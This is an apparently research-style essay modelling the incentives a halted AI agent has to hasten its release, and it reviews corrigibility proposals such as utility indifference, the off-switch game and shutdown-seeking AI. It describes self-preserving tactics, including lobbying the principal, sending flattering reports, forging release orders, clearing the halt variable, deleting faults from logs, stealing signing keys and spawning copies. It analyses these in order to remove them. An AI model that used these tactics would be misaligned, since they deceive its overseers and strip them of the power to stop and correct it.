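The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step it runs and 0 on every halted step. On each halted step, the principal lifts the halt with probability ρ, the release chance. Once it does, the agent runs from the next step onward, and nobody halts it again. As before, γ discounts later rewards.

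The value of running is V_running = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A halted agent earns nothing now. At the next step it will be running with probability ρ and still halted with probability 1 − ρ, so

V_halted = γ [ ρ V_running + (1 − ρ) V_halted ]

Solving for V_halted gives

V_halted = γρ V_running / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

The halt loss, L, is the difference between V_running and V_halted. With 1/(1 − γ) in place of V_running, it simplifies to

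L = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

The same formula follows from counting halted steps. The halt is still in force after k steps with probability (1 − ρ)^k, and a reward k steps away is weighted by γ^k. L is therefore the expected number of halted steps, with later steps weighted less. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Release chance ρ | Average length of the halt in steps | V_halted | Halt loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
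| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90.83 | 9.17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 49.75 | 50.25 |
| 0 | no end | 0 | 100 |

L is the most reward an agent would give up to escape a halt that is about to begin. The differences between rows show what it would give up for an earlier release. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth about 41 steps' reward when the halt begins. It is worth the same a thousand steps later if the agent is still halted, because ρ in this model does not depend on how long the halt has lasted.

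A halted agent gains most from influencing its principal when release is least likely. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 is worth almost 50 steps, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 is worth about 0.04. In general, a small increase in ρ is worth γL² times the size of the increase. The agent therefore gains most from a slight change in the principal's mind when the fault is serious, since the principal will presumably be slowest to lift the halt then.

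An agent that can expect early release has little reason to avoid being halted. At ρ = 0.5, it would give up less than two steps' reward to avoid the halt. This holds whether the principal releases it quickly because the checks are efficient or because the principal is easy to persuade.

The discount factor matters too. With γ at 0.9, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth only about 4 steps. As γ approaches 1, L approaches 1/ρ, the average length of the halt, which is small compared with everything the agent expects to earn. With γ at 0.9999 and ρ at 0.01, the agent loses 99 out of 10,000, whereas it would lose all 10,000 in a permanent shutdown.

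The possibility of release limits one argument that far-sighted agents will resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about an agent that can enter a shutdown state it can never leave. The theorem applies to any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice. If the shutdown state's reward is swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer the best choice for an agent that discounts the future little enough. The theorem does not cover a halted state that the principal can end.

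With no later halts, the loss at ρ = 0.01 is 50.25. If a running agent faces a 1% chance of a new halt at every step, the loss is 33.6. An agent that acted as if it would never be interrupted again would then overvalue its release by about half.

### How an agent could bring release forward

An agent can act before a halt to hasten its release. It can leave a job in a state that only it can finish, so that each day of the halt does the principal more harm. It can also schedule a message asking for release, or start a second program that keeps asking. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as a causal chain that allows for similar advance arrangements. The chain runs from the agent's first decision to the human's request, then to the agent's decision whether to obey, the shutdown itself and the human's utility. Obeying and shutting down are separate links because the first decision may have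 created other agents that do not stop. A standing halt adds a release decision after the shutdown, which the agent's first decision can also affect.

Other ways to seek release are open only during the halt, and only if the halt is incomplete. A software agent that has lost its email account may still be able to write to a log that the principal reads. It might also look for a more lenient operator, forge a release order or clear the halt variable itself. Because a halted agent earns nothing whatever it does, it gives up no reward by spending time on these attempts.

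The agent can also influence what the principal believes, before or during the halt. Months of reassuring reports, or a plausible explanation on the day of the halt, may incline the principal to treat a fault as minor.

If the agent cannot act at all while halted, for example because nobody is running its program, it cannot tamper with the halt or argue for its release. What it did beforehand can still have an effect, since a scheduled message still goes out, an unfinished job stays unfinished and the principal can still read last week's logs. But lobbying before a halt is less attractive than lobbying during one, because it takes time away from work and the halt may never come. If the agent expects a halt at the next step with a probability of 5%, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth about 2 steps' reward to it, compared with 41 once the halt has begun.

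*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a formal test for this kind of influence. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, with the agent's decision at one end and its utility at the other. The agent has a reason to control a variable X, called an "instrumental control incentive", if its expected utility would change under every optimal policy when X alone took the value that a different decision would have given it.

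"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that a causal influence diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. In the paper's example, a program recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may gain by changing the opinions. For a halted agent, the path runs from its reports through the principal's judgement and the release to the reward it earns afterwards. The agent can therefore have an incentive to control both the judgement and the release.

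Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from the value of control, which a variable has if the agent would gain from setting it, whether or not the agent can. If the agent cannot influence the release decision, release may still have value of control and the halt loss may still be 50, but the agent has no way to reduce that loss.

The diagrams show where an incentive is possible, but Everitt and colleagues note that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram can be identical whether or not the principal is about to release the agent anyway. In the halt-loss model, the agent has almost nothing to gain from persuading a principal who is about to release it, but a great deal to gain from persuading one who has no such plan.

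### Lobbying over a stop button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that lobbies people about a stop button. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1. A petrol car is worth 2 until the people press the button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent does not lobby them, they press it at the end of step 6.

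The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Lobbying means building one car fewer, a loss of 2, while each extra step before the press brings in 10 more than the same step would afterwards. Holtman gave the agent perfect knowledge of how its world works and varied how many steps one act of lobbying could move the press.

With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars until the people pressed the button, then electric cars. If it had any lobbying power, it lobbied to delay the press. Once each act of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people did not press the button within the factory's lifetime. Whenever they did press it, the agent switched to electric cars if it still had time to build any. An agent can thus obey a stop order faithfully and still try to change when the order comes. Similarly,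 a halted agent might respect every detail of its halt while trying to shorten it.

Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. It did not lobby when the reward was exactly 2, which made work after the press as valuable as work before it. The halt-loss model behaves the same way. If the agent earned h on each halted step instead of 0, the halt loss would be (1 − h)/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). This is zero only when h is 1, and when h is greater than 1 the agent gains from being halted and from staying halted.

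The people in Holtman's factory never release the button once they have pressed it, so his agent cannot lobby for a release. A halted agent would probably have more reason to lobby than his does, because it is not making cars and so would lose no production by lobbying.

In one stop mechanism Holtman suggests, the agent may pursue its normal goals only while a remote centre keeps sending messages signed with a secret key, and silence counts as a press of the stop button. The agent could forge a release by stealing the key and sending the messages to itself, so Holtman recommends security measures that would make it give up a lot to steal the key. In the halt-loss model, with γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.01, release at the next step is worth about 49 steps' reward more than waiting, which suggests that the agent would have to lose more than that by stealing the key.

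### Preparing for a halt

An agent's owners would want it to do some of the things it does about a coming halt, such as the preparation that Orseau and Armstrong want before a scheduled stop. For example, the agent might save its files and leave a list that a colleague can work from.

In the model, this kind of preparation reduces the halt loss without changing ρ. Suppose a colleague takes over the saved work and achieves 0.6 per step, and the agent's reward includes the colleague's output. With ρ at 0.01, the halt loss falls from 50.25 to 20.1. The gain from raising ρ to 0.1 falls from 41 steps to about 16, so an agent that has handed over its work well has less reason to seek release.

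What a halted agent gains from being released depends on whose work earns it reward. A robot rewarded only for boxes it carries itself gains nothing by handing over its list. It may even lose by doing so, because a principal whose warehouse runs smoothly without the robot has less reason to release it soon. Such a robot does better by being hard to replace, which is a good argument for rewarding the finished job instead of the robot's own share of it.

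One can tell preparation from influence by holding the release decision fixed and asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act as it did. This test adapts the comparison Everitt and colleagues use to define their incentive. Saving files counts as preparation, since the files are useful whenever release comes and whoever opens them, but deleting a fault from the log counts as influence because its only benefit is an earlier release.

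The test also flags some behaviour that principals want. A robot fails it by repairing its own gripper, or honestly reporting the cause of the fault, solely to be released. The contractor who fixes a fault to get a stop-work order lifted is acting similarly, and nobody objects. Unlike the altered log, the repair changes the thing the principal is judging and not just how it looks. Failing the test is therefore a reason to examine what the agent did, but it doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong.

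### A benchmark that seeks its own release

Safe interruptibility rules out lobbying for release when the halt is an override, because the environment µ then contains no halt. The benchmark policy, π^µ, gains nothing by hastening the release order. The agent can observe the order, but the order doesn't affect what π^µ can earn, because the value of π^µ is defined as though it always chooses its own actions.

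If the owners cut the robot's power instead, the environment µ includes the halt, the chance that the principal will end it, and everything that affects that chance. π^µ is then the policy that earns the most reward in a world with power cuts, and an agent that follows it may seek release.

For example, suppose the robot can spend one step sending a flattering status report, which raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 if the power fails at the next step. The robot gives up 1 unit of reward to send the report and saves about 41 if the power fails, so the best policy is to send it whenever the chance of a failure exceeds about 2.5%. An agent must learn this policy to count as safely interruptible. If the robot can observe the state of the power and explores enough, the theorem showing that Q-learning is safely interruptible also guarantees that the robot will learn to send the reports.

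A policy that maximises reward while allowing for interruptions is not in general safely interruptible when the halt is an override. If the designers make the same halt part of the environment instead, that policy is the benchmark for safe interruptibility.

Cutting the power makes a halt harder to get round, but it may also lead a well-trained agent to learn to seek release.

### If switching off is not final

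In the halt-loss model, the agent learns nothing about the quality of its work from being halted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that does learn something from a halt. The robot aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action that would give her utility U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

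Suppose the robot thinks U, the action's value to the human, is 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human is rational and knows U, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, asking is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

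The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she always blocks the bad action but also blocks the good one 60% of the time. Asking is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, which is less than 4, so the robot does better to bypass her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to other beliefs and kinds of human error but keeps the assumption that being switched off is worth 0.

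The calculation changes if the halt is reversible and the human keeps thinking while the robot is off. If the action was good, she discovers her mistake with probability ρ at each step and releases the robot, which then carries out the action. If the action was bad, she never releases the robot. A mistaken halt now delays the good action, worth 10, instead of preventing it. With γ at 0.99, the blocked good action is still worth 9.1 when the halt begins if ρ is 0.1, and 5.0 if ρ is 0.01. Asking is worth about 7.6 when ρ is 0.1 and 5.6 when ρ is 0.01, so the robot does better to ask in both cases.

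Reversibility thus gives the robot a reason to defer to people whose mistakes would otherwise make deferring a bad choice. It also adds a decision to the original game, because a halted robot must choose whether to wait or force its own release. This human blocks good actions so often that a halted robot should still assign a probability of 71% to its action being good. Forcing its release and acting at once would be worth about 1.2. Waiting is worth more, 6.4 if ρ is 0.1 and 3.5 if ρ is 0.01, because the human will release the robot only if the action is good. Waiting is worse only if ρ is below about 0.002, which means that she takes more than 500 steps on average to notice a mistake.

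This robot would therefore wait if the human responds reasonably quickly, but override her if she is very slow. While it waits, it gains by helping her find out whether the action is good, because she then releases a good action sooner and keeps a bad one blocked. If she never made mistakes, a halt would prove the action was bad, and the robot would have no reason to seek release unless someone could fix the problem during the halt.

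This reasoning is weaker for long halts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot has other sources of information, it may gain by disabling the switch, consulting them and then deciding for itself. A robot that can still read and calculate while halted has plenty of time to consult them. If it becomes certain that its action is good, it no longer has a reason to wait for someone who might be wrong.

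A robot may not defer even to a rational human if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which of two types of code it has. In the best joint strategy, the assistant runs one type without asking and asks about the other. The human can then infer from a request which code the assistant has, and decide based on her operating system version. After a long halt, a principal and an agent may well know different things, so the same problem could arise over whether to release the agent.

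The human's decision must also depend on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if she chose at random, the robot could do at least as well by either acting or switching itself off, whichever is better. A halt that ends on a fixed date is similar, because the robot learns nothing about its action from the date.

This applies only to a robot that is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building an agent that optimises a human's utility is itself a difficult open problem. A warehouse robot rewarded for boxes loses reward when somebody halts it, whatever the reason, so the halt-loss model describes it better. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to an environment with many states. There, the agent defers because of the rewards it has learned from, not because it is uncertain about the human's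 goals.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) have the robot maximise people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals those are. In one example, the robot has separate pause and destroy buttons, and it may keep only the pause button working. The halt-loss table suggests why it might treat the buttons differently. At γ = 0.99, an agent loses about 9 steps' reward from a pause that ends with a probability of 0.1 per step, and 100 steps' reward from destruction. An agent may therefore accept a halt it expects to end and resist one it doesn't expect to end.

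### When release is worth nothing to the agent

An agent has no incentive to hasten its release if, for example, an override halts it and its learning rule ignores the override. Q-learning values each halted step as if the chance of release, ρ, were 1, so the real chance doesn't affect the values it learns. The override alone doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent that plans ahead and counts the steps it will lose can still gain from an earlier release.

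The incentive also disappears if the agent places no value on later reward, because with γ at 0 the halt loss is 1 for every value of ρ. But such an agent is of little use for most work. The warehouse robot, for example, would never have a reason to go outside for boxes.

Finally, the agent may have no influence over ρ. It then cannot gain by lobbying, but the halt loss is as large as before, so the agent has just as much reason to avoid being halted.

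An agent with an incentive need not act on it. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Thornley about agents that can change the chance that somebody presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, such an agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it expects to do better without it. The same reasoning suggests that a halted agent would raise ρ if it could. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

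Thorstad argues that this may fail once a human has asked the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may dislike defying it. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than not, but drops it when told. The comparison is a good reason not to predict behaviour directly from a table of halt losses. But it assumes that the agent cares about what people want, and a reward for boxes does not ensure this.

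Of the conditions that remove the incentive, a lack of influence over ρ looks easiest to arrange, because it requires no change to the agent. A principal could fix the length of every halt in advance or draw it at random, regardless of what the agent did. But most principals halt an agent because something has gone wrong, and they want evidence that the problem is solved before they release it. Much of that evidence comes from the agent's behaviour and records. Using it gives the agent some influence over its release, but a principal who ignores it may release an agent that is still faulty.

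## Ways to remove the agent's interest in its release

A halted agent has a motive to hasten its release as long as it values release and its conduct can influence the principal. The simplest deterrent is a penalty for lobbying the principal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, raising the per-step chance of release ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth about 41 steps' reward to a halted agent. If the principal catches only one attempt in ten, the penalty has to exceed about 410 steps' reward.

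Soares and colleagues object to penalizing manipulation, however large the penalty. They argue that an agent with a motive to sway people will search for ways to do so that fall outside the designers' definition of manipulation, and that running such a search is unsafe even if the designers expect it to fail. They write that if a toaster is going to burn the bread, nobody should add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

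Perez describes a stricter rule from Benavoli and colleagues, who would rank a shutdown command above every other objective because they proved that no finite penalty on an ordinary utility scale can make disobeying the command impermissible. An agent that follows this rule would obey a halt whatever the effect on its other objectives. But it could still lobby for release, because asking for release doesn't disobey the halt.

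Other proposals go after the motive itself.

### Paying the agent for the halt

The oldest method is compensation. If the agent receives exactly the reward it loses by being halted, it has no reason to avoid the halt. Soares and colleagues prove that the amount matters. If the compensation is too small, the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too large, the agent will give up some reward to get the button pressed, and may do deliberate harm so that people press it.

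Shutdown is final in their model, but for a standing halt the designers also have to consider when the agent will resume work. Suppose they assume that the halt is permanent and compensate the agent with a reward of 100, which is everything it would have received by working. If ρ is really 0.1, the agent also gets to work again after its release. That is worth about 91 when the halt begins, so the agent gains that much from being halted. If the designers instead assume a halt of one step and give a reward of 1, while ρ is really 0.01, about 49 of the agent's loss remains uncompensated.

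A compensating reward that matches the true loss would be 50.25 at ρ = 0.01. The agent is then exactly as well off halted as running, so it has no reason to avoid the halt or seek it. But it still gains from being released. It receives the reward when the halt begins and keeps it whatever happens next, so raising ρ to 0.1 is worth 41 to it, the same as without compensation.

The agent can also exploit the estimate of ρ. If it makes the fault look serious before the halt, the designers will expect a slow release and give it 50. It then explains the fault away, ρ rises to 0.1, and it ends up about 41 ahead.

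### Taking the payment back on release

The designers could penalize the agent when somebody releases it. The table shows the effects of different rewards and penalties. An agent that nobody halts has a value of 100.

| Paid when the halt begins | Charged on release | Release chance ρ | Value of being halted, payment included | Gain to a halted agent from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 190.8 | 9.2 |
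| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| 50.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 50.25 | 50.25 | 0.01 | 75 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | any | 100 | 0 |

Simply taking back the 50.25 does not work. The agent still gains 25 from release, and it now loses 25 from the halt because it expects to lose some of its compensation later.

The charge has to match what the agent will earn after release, which is 100. A released agent then expects zero net reward, as does a halted one, so it gains nothing by moving from one condition to the other. The 100 it receives at the start makes up for this. ρ drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate it and the agent gains nothing by distorting the estimate.

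Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general rule that produces both figures. When designers switch an agent from one reward function to another, they add the reward it expected under the old function and subtract the reward it expects under the new one. Switching from work to a halt adds 100 − 0, and switching back adds 0 − 100. They prove that with one such switch, at a set time, the agent pursues the old reward as well as it can before the switch and the new reward as well as it can afterwards. A released robot would therefore carry boxes as usual, because it can no longer change the deduction.

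A matching deduction removes the agent's interest in release as long as the designers keep it up to date. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown will stop being so if it wins the lottery. If orders at the warehouse double during a halt, work after release is worth 200, and a deduction still set at 100 leaves the robot 100 to gain from release.

### What indifference costs

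An agent that receives full compensation has no reason to prepare for a halt. Soares and colleagues imagine one that is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. But they prove that it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so, however much damage the moving machines would cause after a press, because the compensation makes up for the damage too. The warehouse robot would likewise not put down its crate or save its files.

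Compensation can also reward an agent for getting itself halted at the right moment. In the formula of Soares and colleagues, the agent receives what it would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. Their example is a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, for an expected value of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation is then 10, so the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin falls. Under the same formula, a warehouse robot would arrange to be halted on days with few orders.

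Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by calculating the compensatory reward from what has actually happened up to the switch. After tails, the agent could expect nothing more, so it would receive no compensation for the press.

Where the designers measure the loss also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensating the system for shutdown with a reward equal to what it would expect to earn once it has reached the button. This does not necessarily stop the system from avoiding the button, and in the paper's example the system accepts shutdown only because avoiding the button would earn it slightly less reward. The paper suggests instead giving the system a reward equal to what it would expect to earn by avoiding shutdown.

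Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent would expect to neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest making the terms slightly unequal, so that the agent does a little better by keeping the correction. Yudkowsky similarly objects that a sufficiently advanced AI would have no reason to preserve interruptibility in its own code.

To use compensation, designers need to know how much reward the agent expects, but they don't need to understand what it is trying to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this as the main advantage, since people may be unable to understand a complicated reward function but can still add a number to it.

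### A chance event between the order and the release

Armstrong's original proposal put a chance event on the path of the shutdown signal and adjusted the AI's utility so that the AI valued both outcomes of the event equally. *Utility indifference* (2010) suggests using a quantum measurement that lets the signal through with very high probability.

For each possible history up to the measurement, the adjustment subtracts the average utility of the worlds where the signal gets through and adds the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. This preserves the differences in utility among the worlds where the signal gets through, so the AI still prefers some of them to others.

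Designers could put the same device between a release order and the latch that keeps an agent halted. Suppose the order fails to get through once in a million times, and the principal then has to send it again. An agent that values both results equally will act during the halt as if no release order could get through, so it gains nothing by persuading the principal to release it. The designers can't remove the rare failure because, as Armstrong notes, the calculation may divide zero by zero if one of the results has a probability of zero.

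This method covers only releases that depend on the chance event. An agent that can start a copy of itself on another server does not need the release order, and would still gain as much from the copy. The agent would also plan as if every halt were permanent. At ρ = 0.01, this raises the loss it expects from a halt from 50 to 100. The designers would therefore need a second chance event for the stop order, or the agent would resist being halted more strongly than before.

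### Preferring only between lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better without a press. In Thorstad's presentation of the theorem, an agent that prefers what follows a press will also press the button itself. Thornley therefore proposes an agent that has no preference between the button being pressed and left unpressed.

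Under his principle, the agent may prefer one possible history to another only if both have the same length. Among histories of 100 steps it prefers those with more reward, and likewise among histories of 200 steps, but it has no preference between a history of 100 steps and one of 200.

Having no preference between lives of different lengths is different from valuing them equally. An agent that values a short life and a long one equally will prefer the long one if it gains a single extra coin. An agent with no preference across lengths still has none after somebody adds one coin or a thousand. This approach therefore doesn't need a compensating payment, which could become wrong when the agent's prospects change.

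In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes to train this into agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose histories of the same length. Thorstad describes a test by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on small grids. The game ends after a few steps, but an agent can make it last longer by moving onto a button. In one example, the button extends the game from two steps to five. Ordinary agents learn to press the button every time because they can collect more coins in the longer game. Agents trained by the new method choose between the two lengths at random and collect as many coins as they can within the chosen length.

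Cullen and colleagues scored this randomness with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent picks a given length. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Their agents came close to the best possible score.

Unlike these games, a standing halt raises the question of whether halted time counts towards the length of a life. Suppose two robots are both halted now. The owners will scrap one in 1,000 steps, whatever it has done by then, and the other once it has worked for 1,000 steps, however long that takes.

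| | Release after 100 steps | Release after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapped on a fixed date: total length | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scrapped on a fixed date: working steps | 900 | 400 |
| Scrapped when worn out: total length | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Scrapped when worn out: working steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Neither way of counting time removes both robots' interest in release. If halted time counts toward the length of a life, the first robot's two possible lives are equally long. It can then prefer the one with 900 steps of reward, so it gains from early release like any ordinary agent. If only working time counts, the first robot has no preference, but the second robot's two lives are equally long, and it prefers to start work sooner because it discounts later reward.

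The designers could allow the agent to prefer one life to another only when both lives have the same halted time and the same working time. Neither robot would then have a preference between release after 100 steps and release after 600. This looks like the right extension of Thornley's principle, although the agents would need training on halts of many lengths to learn it.

Designers could also treat the halt as a shutdown, so that the agent's life ends when the halt begins and a new life starts on release. A halted agent would then have nothing to gain from being released, since the work after release would belong to the next life. But the job continues after a pause, and an agent that cares only about the time before the halt has no reason to leave its work in a state that it can pick up again.

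Even the extended principle may not stop an agent from lobbying during a halt. An agent that collects as many coins as it can within each length won't lobby while it is working, because spending coins to change the length would leave it with fewer coins whichever length it got. During a halt it earns nothing, so lobbying costs it nothing, and an agent that has learned to pick among lengths at random might lobby about half the time. The designers could make lobbying slightly costly during a halt, for example by giving the agent a small reward for standing still. A small cost is enough for this agent, whereas an ordinary agent would lobby unless the cost exceeded 41.

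Thorstad's main criticism is that the method makes agents less useful. If pressing the button gives access to a thousand more coins, the trained agent still presses it only half the time. He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its effect on how long it will run. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

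The criticism is weaker for standing halts. In the coin game, somebody who wants coins also wants the agent to press the button. During a halt, the principal is supposed to decide how long it lasts, so an agent that makes no effort to shorten it is doing what the principal wants. The principal still loses something if it needs a form from the robot before an inspection and the form's only benefit to the robot is an earlier release, because the robot then has no reason of its own to fill it in.

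### Agents whose aim is to be off

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which they argue is easier to define than the alternatives. An AI with the goal of making paperclips may gather resources and protect itself, whereas one with the goal of being shut down will press its own off button if it can reach it. If a shutdown-seeking AI learns to escape human control, it shuts itself down instead of doing harm.

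Conitzer (2026) works out a similar design in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work if it can't achieve that. The designers put it inside two sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world, and place the off button between them. They deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that an AI with any ability that would worry them could escape it and reach the button. For instance, they might set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then achieve its goal at once.

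The agent now has an interest in preventing its release. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each step it is off and 0 for each step it runs. With γ at 0.99, being switched off is worth 100 if nobody ever restarts it. If its owners restart it with a probability of 0.1 per step and it never gets back to the button, being switched off is worth about 9. The agent therefore gains about 91 by preventing its own restart. It can't do anything once it is off, so it has to act beforehand, perhaps by deleting its backups or leaving another program to guard the switch.

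Conitzer worries about such precautions even without a restart. He doesn't want the AI to launch other powerful systems to make sure it has shut down, or to delay its shutdown while it arranges the world in its favour. He would tell the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, and he would make the button so fast and reliable that precautions are unnecessary.

An easy button also reduces the agent's interest in preventing restarts. If the agent can press it again one step after every restart, being switched off is worth 91, even though its owners keep turning it back on, so it gains only 9 by preventing restarts. But owners who want work from an agent will be tempted to make the button harder to reach each time. Conitzer accepts that turning the AI back on might make sense after people have studied what happened, but says the failsafe was pointless if they just make shutdown harder and carry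 on. In the halt model, making shutdown harder also raises the agent's gain from preventing its next restart from 9 to as much as 91.

In another proposed arrangement, the AI's only goal is to be off, and its developers promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. This suits a task that needs doing only once. A warehouse robot that is switched on again every morning has little reason to value the promise.

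The agent's interest in its release depends largely on how the designers define its goal. If they reward the state of being off, the agent has an incentive to stay off. If they reward each shutdown, it gains from being restarted, because it can then shut down again. If they reward only the first shutdown after each start, nothing that happens after that shutdown matters to the agent, including a restart. The last definition fits a standing halt best, because the principal can release the agent with a fresh goal and the agent has no reason to prevent or seek its release.

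The main objection to shutdown-seeking, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent unable to reach its button may threaten or harm people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. A standing halt makes the problem worse if the agent wants to stay off, because the agent would have to frighten people enough that they never turn it back on. If the agent is rewarded for only the first shutdown, it would need to do no more harm than the original objection describes.

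The scheme could also work for years and then fail at a bad moment. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that fails to escape for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. If it then reached its button, its owners would have strong reason to restart it at once, before anyone had found out what new ability had let it escape.

### Leaving out the path through the principal

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. The designers mark some part of the world, such as a person's opinions, that the agent should not use as a means to an end. The agent's objective then counts only the reward that its actions bring about by routes that do not pass through the marked part.

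For a halted agent, the designers would mark the principal's judgement about release. When the program evaluates an action, it holds ρ at the value it would have had under some default behaviour, such as keeping the routine log and sending nothing else. With ρ held at 0.01, the robot would lose one step's reward by sending the flattering status report and gain nothing, so it does not send it.

The robot still benefits from saving its files for a colleague. In the earlier example, this reduced the halt loss from 50.25 to 20.1 without changing ρ, so the robot gains about 30 from having saved them whenever a halt comes. This is a clear advantage over compensation, which removes the reason to prepare along with the reason to lobby. The robot would also still repair its gripper, because it earns more with a working gripper after release, whenever that comes.

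Armstrong and O'Rourke work through a similar method with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It can ask a guest for identification, but loses 1 for doing so. A human checks 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake the human finds. Half the guests are adults, and the robot's guess from a guest's appearance is right two times in three. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, so it learns to give one to everybody.

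Their remedy is to make the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. This depends only on the guest's age, so the robot can't change it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event like this "unriggable", meaning that its expected probability is the same whatever the agent does. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

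For a standing halt, the corresponding question is whether the principal would have released the agent if it had followed the default behaviour. This is harder to answer than a question about somebody's age because it requires a model of how the principal makes decisions. The answer may also differ from what the principal actually does. If the model predicts a release at step 100 but the principal releases the robot at step 50, the objective still treats the robot as halted for the next fifty steps, so the robot has no reason to work. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method doesn't suit cases where people want to control the agent through the actual event.

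They offer a second method for those cases. At the concert, it counts drinks only for guests whose identification the human has checked. The robot can't influence who gets checked and usually doesn't know, so it treats every guest as if they might have been checked. A principal could similarly send 1% of halts, chosen at random, to an outside inspector who uses no evidence that the agent can affect. Only these halts would count towards the agent's reward. The agent would then gain nothing by lobbying the principal, but it would still work normally after any release in case that halt was one that counted. The agent must not be able to tell which halts go to the inspector, or it will ignore all the others.

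A path-specific objective doesn't make the agent easier to halt. With ρ held at 0.01, the agent still expects to lose 50 from a halt and so has a reason to avoid one, unless the designers also mark the decision to halt it. The expected loss depends on the choice of default. If the principal would never release an agent that only keeps a routine log, the program sets ρ at 0, and the agent expects to lose 100.

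Because the objective leaves the agent with no interest in the principal's judgement, the agent gains nothing by deceiving the principal, but it also gains nothing by explaining the fault honestly. The designers would have to reward accurate reports separately, whether or not the reports led to release.

### Release rules that the agent cannot influence

A principal can instead leave the agent's objective unchanged and make release independent of its conduct. The principal could set a fixed term, draw lots, or have an inspector decide from evidence the agent cannot affect, such as another firm's test of the robot's brakes. This works whatever the agent wants, which is an advantage because the designers may have failed to train the objective they intended.

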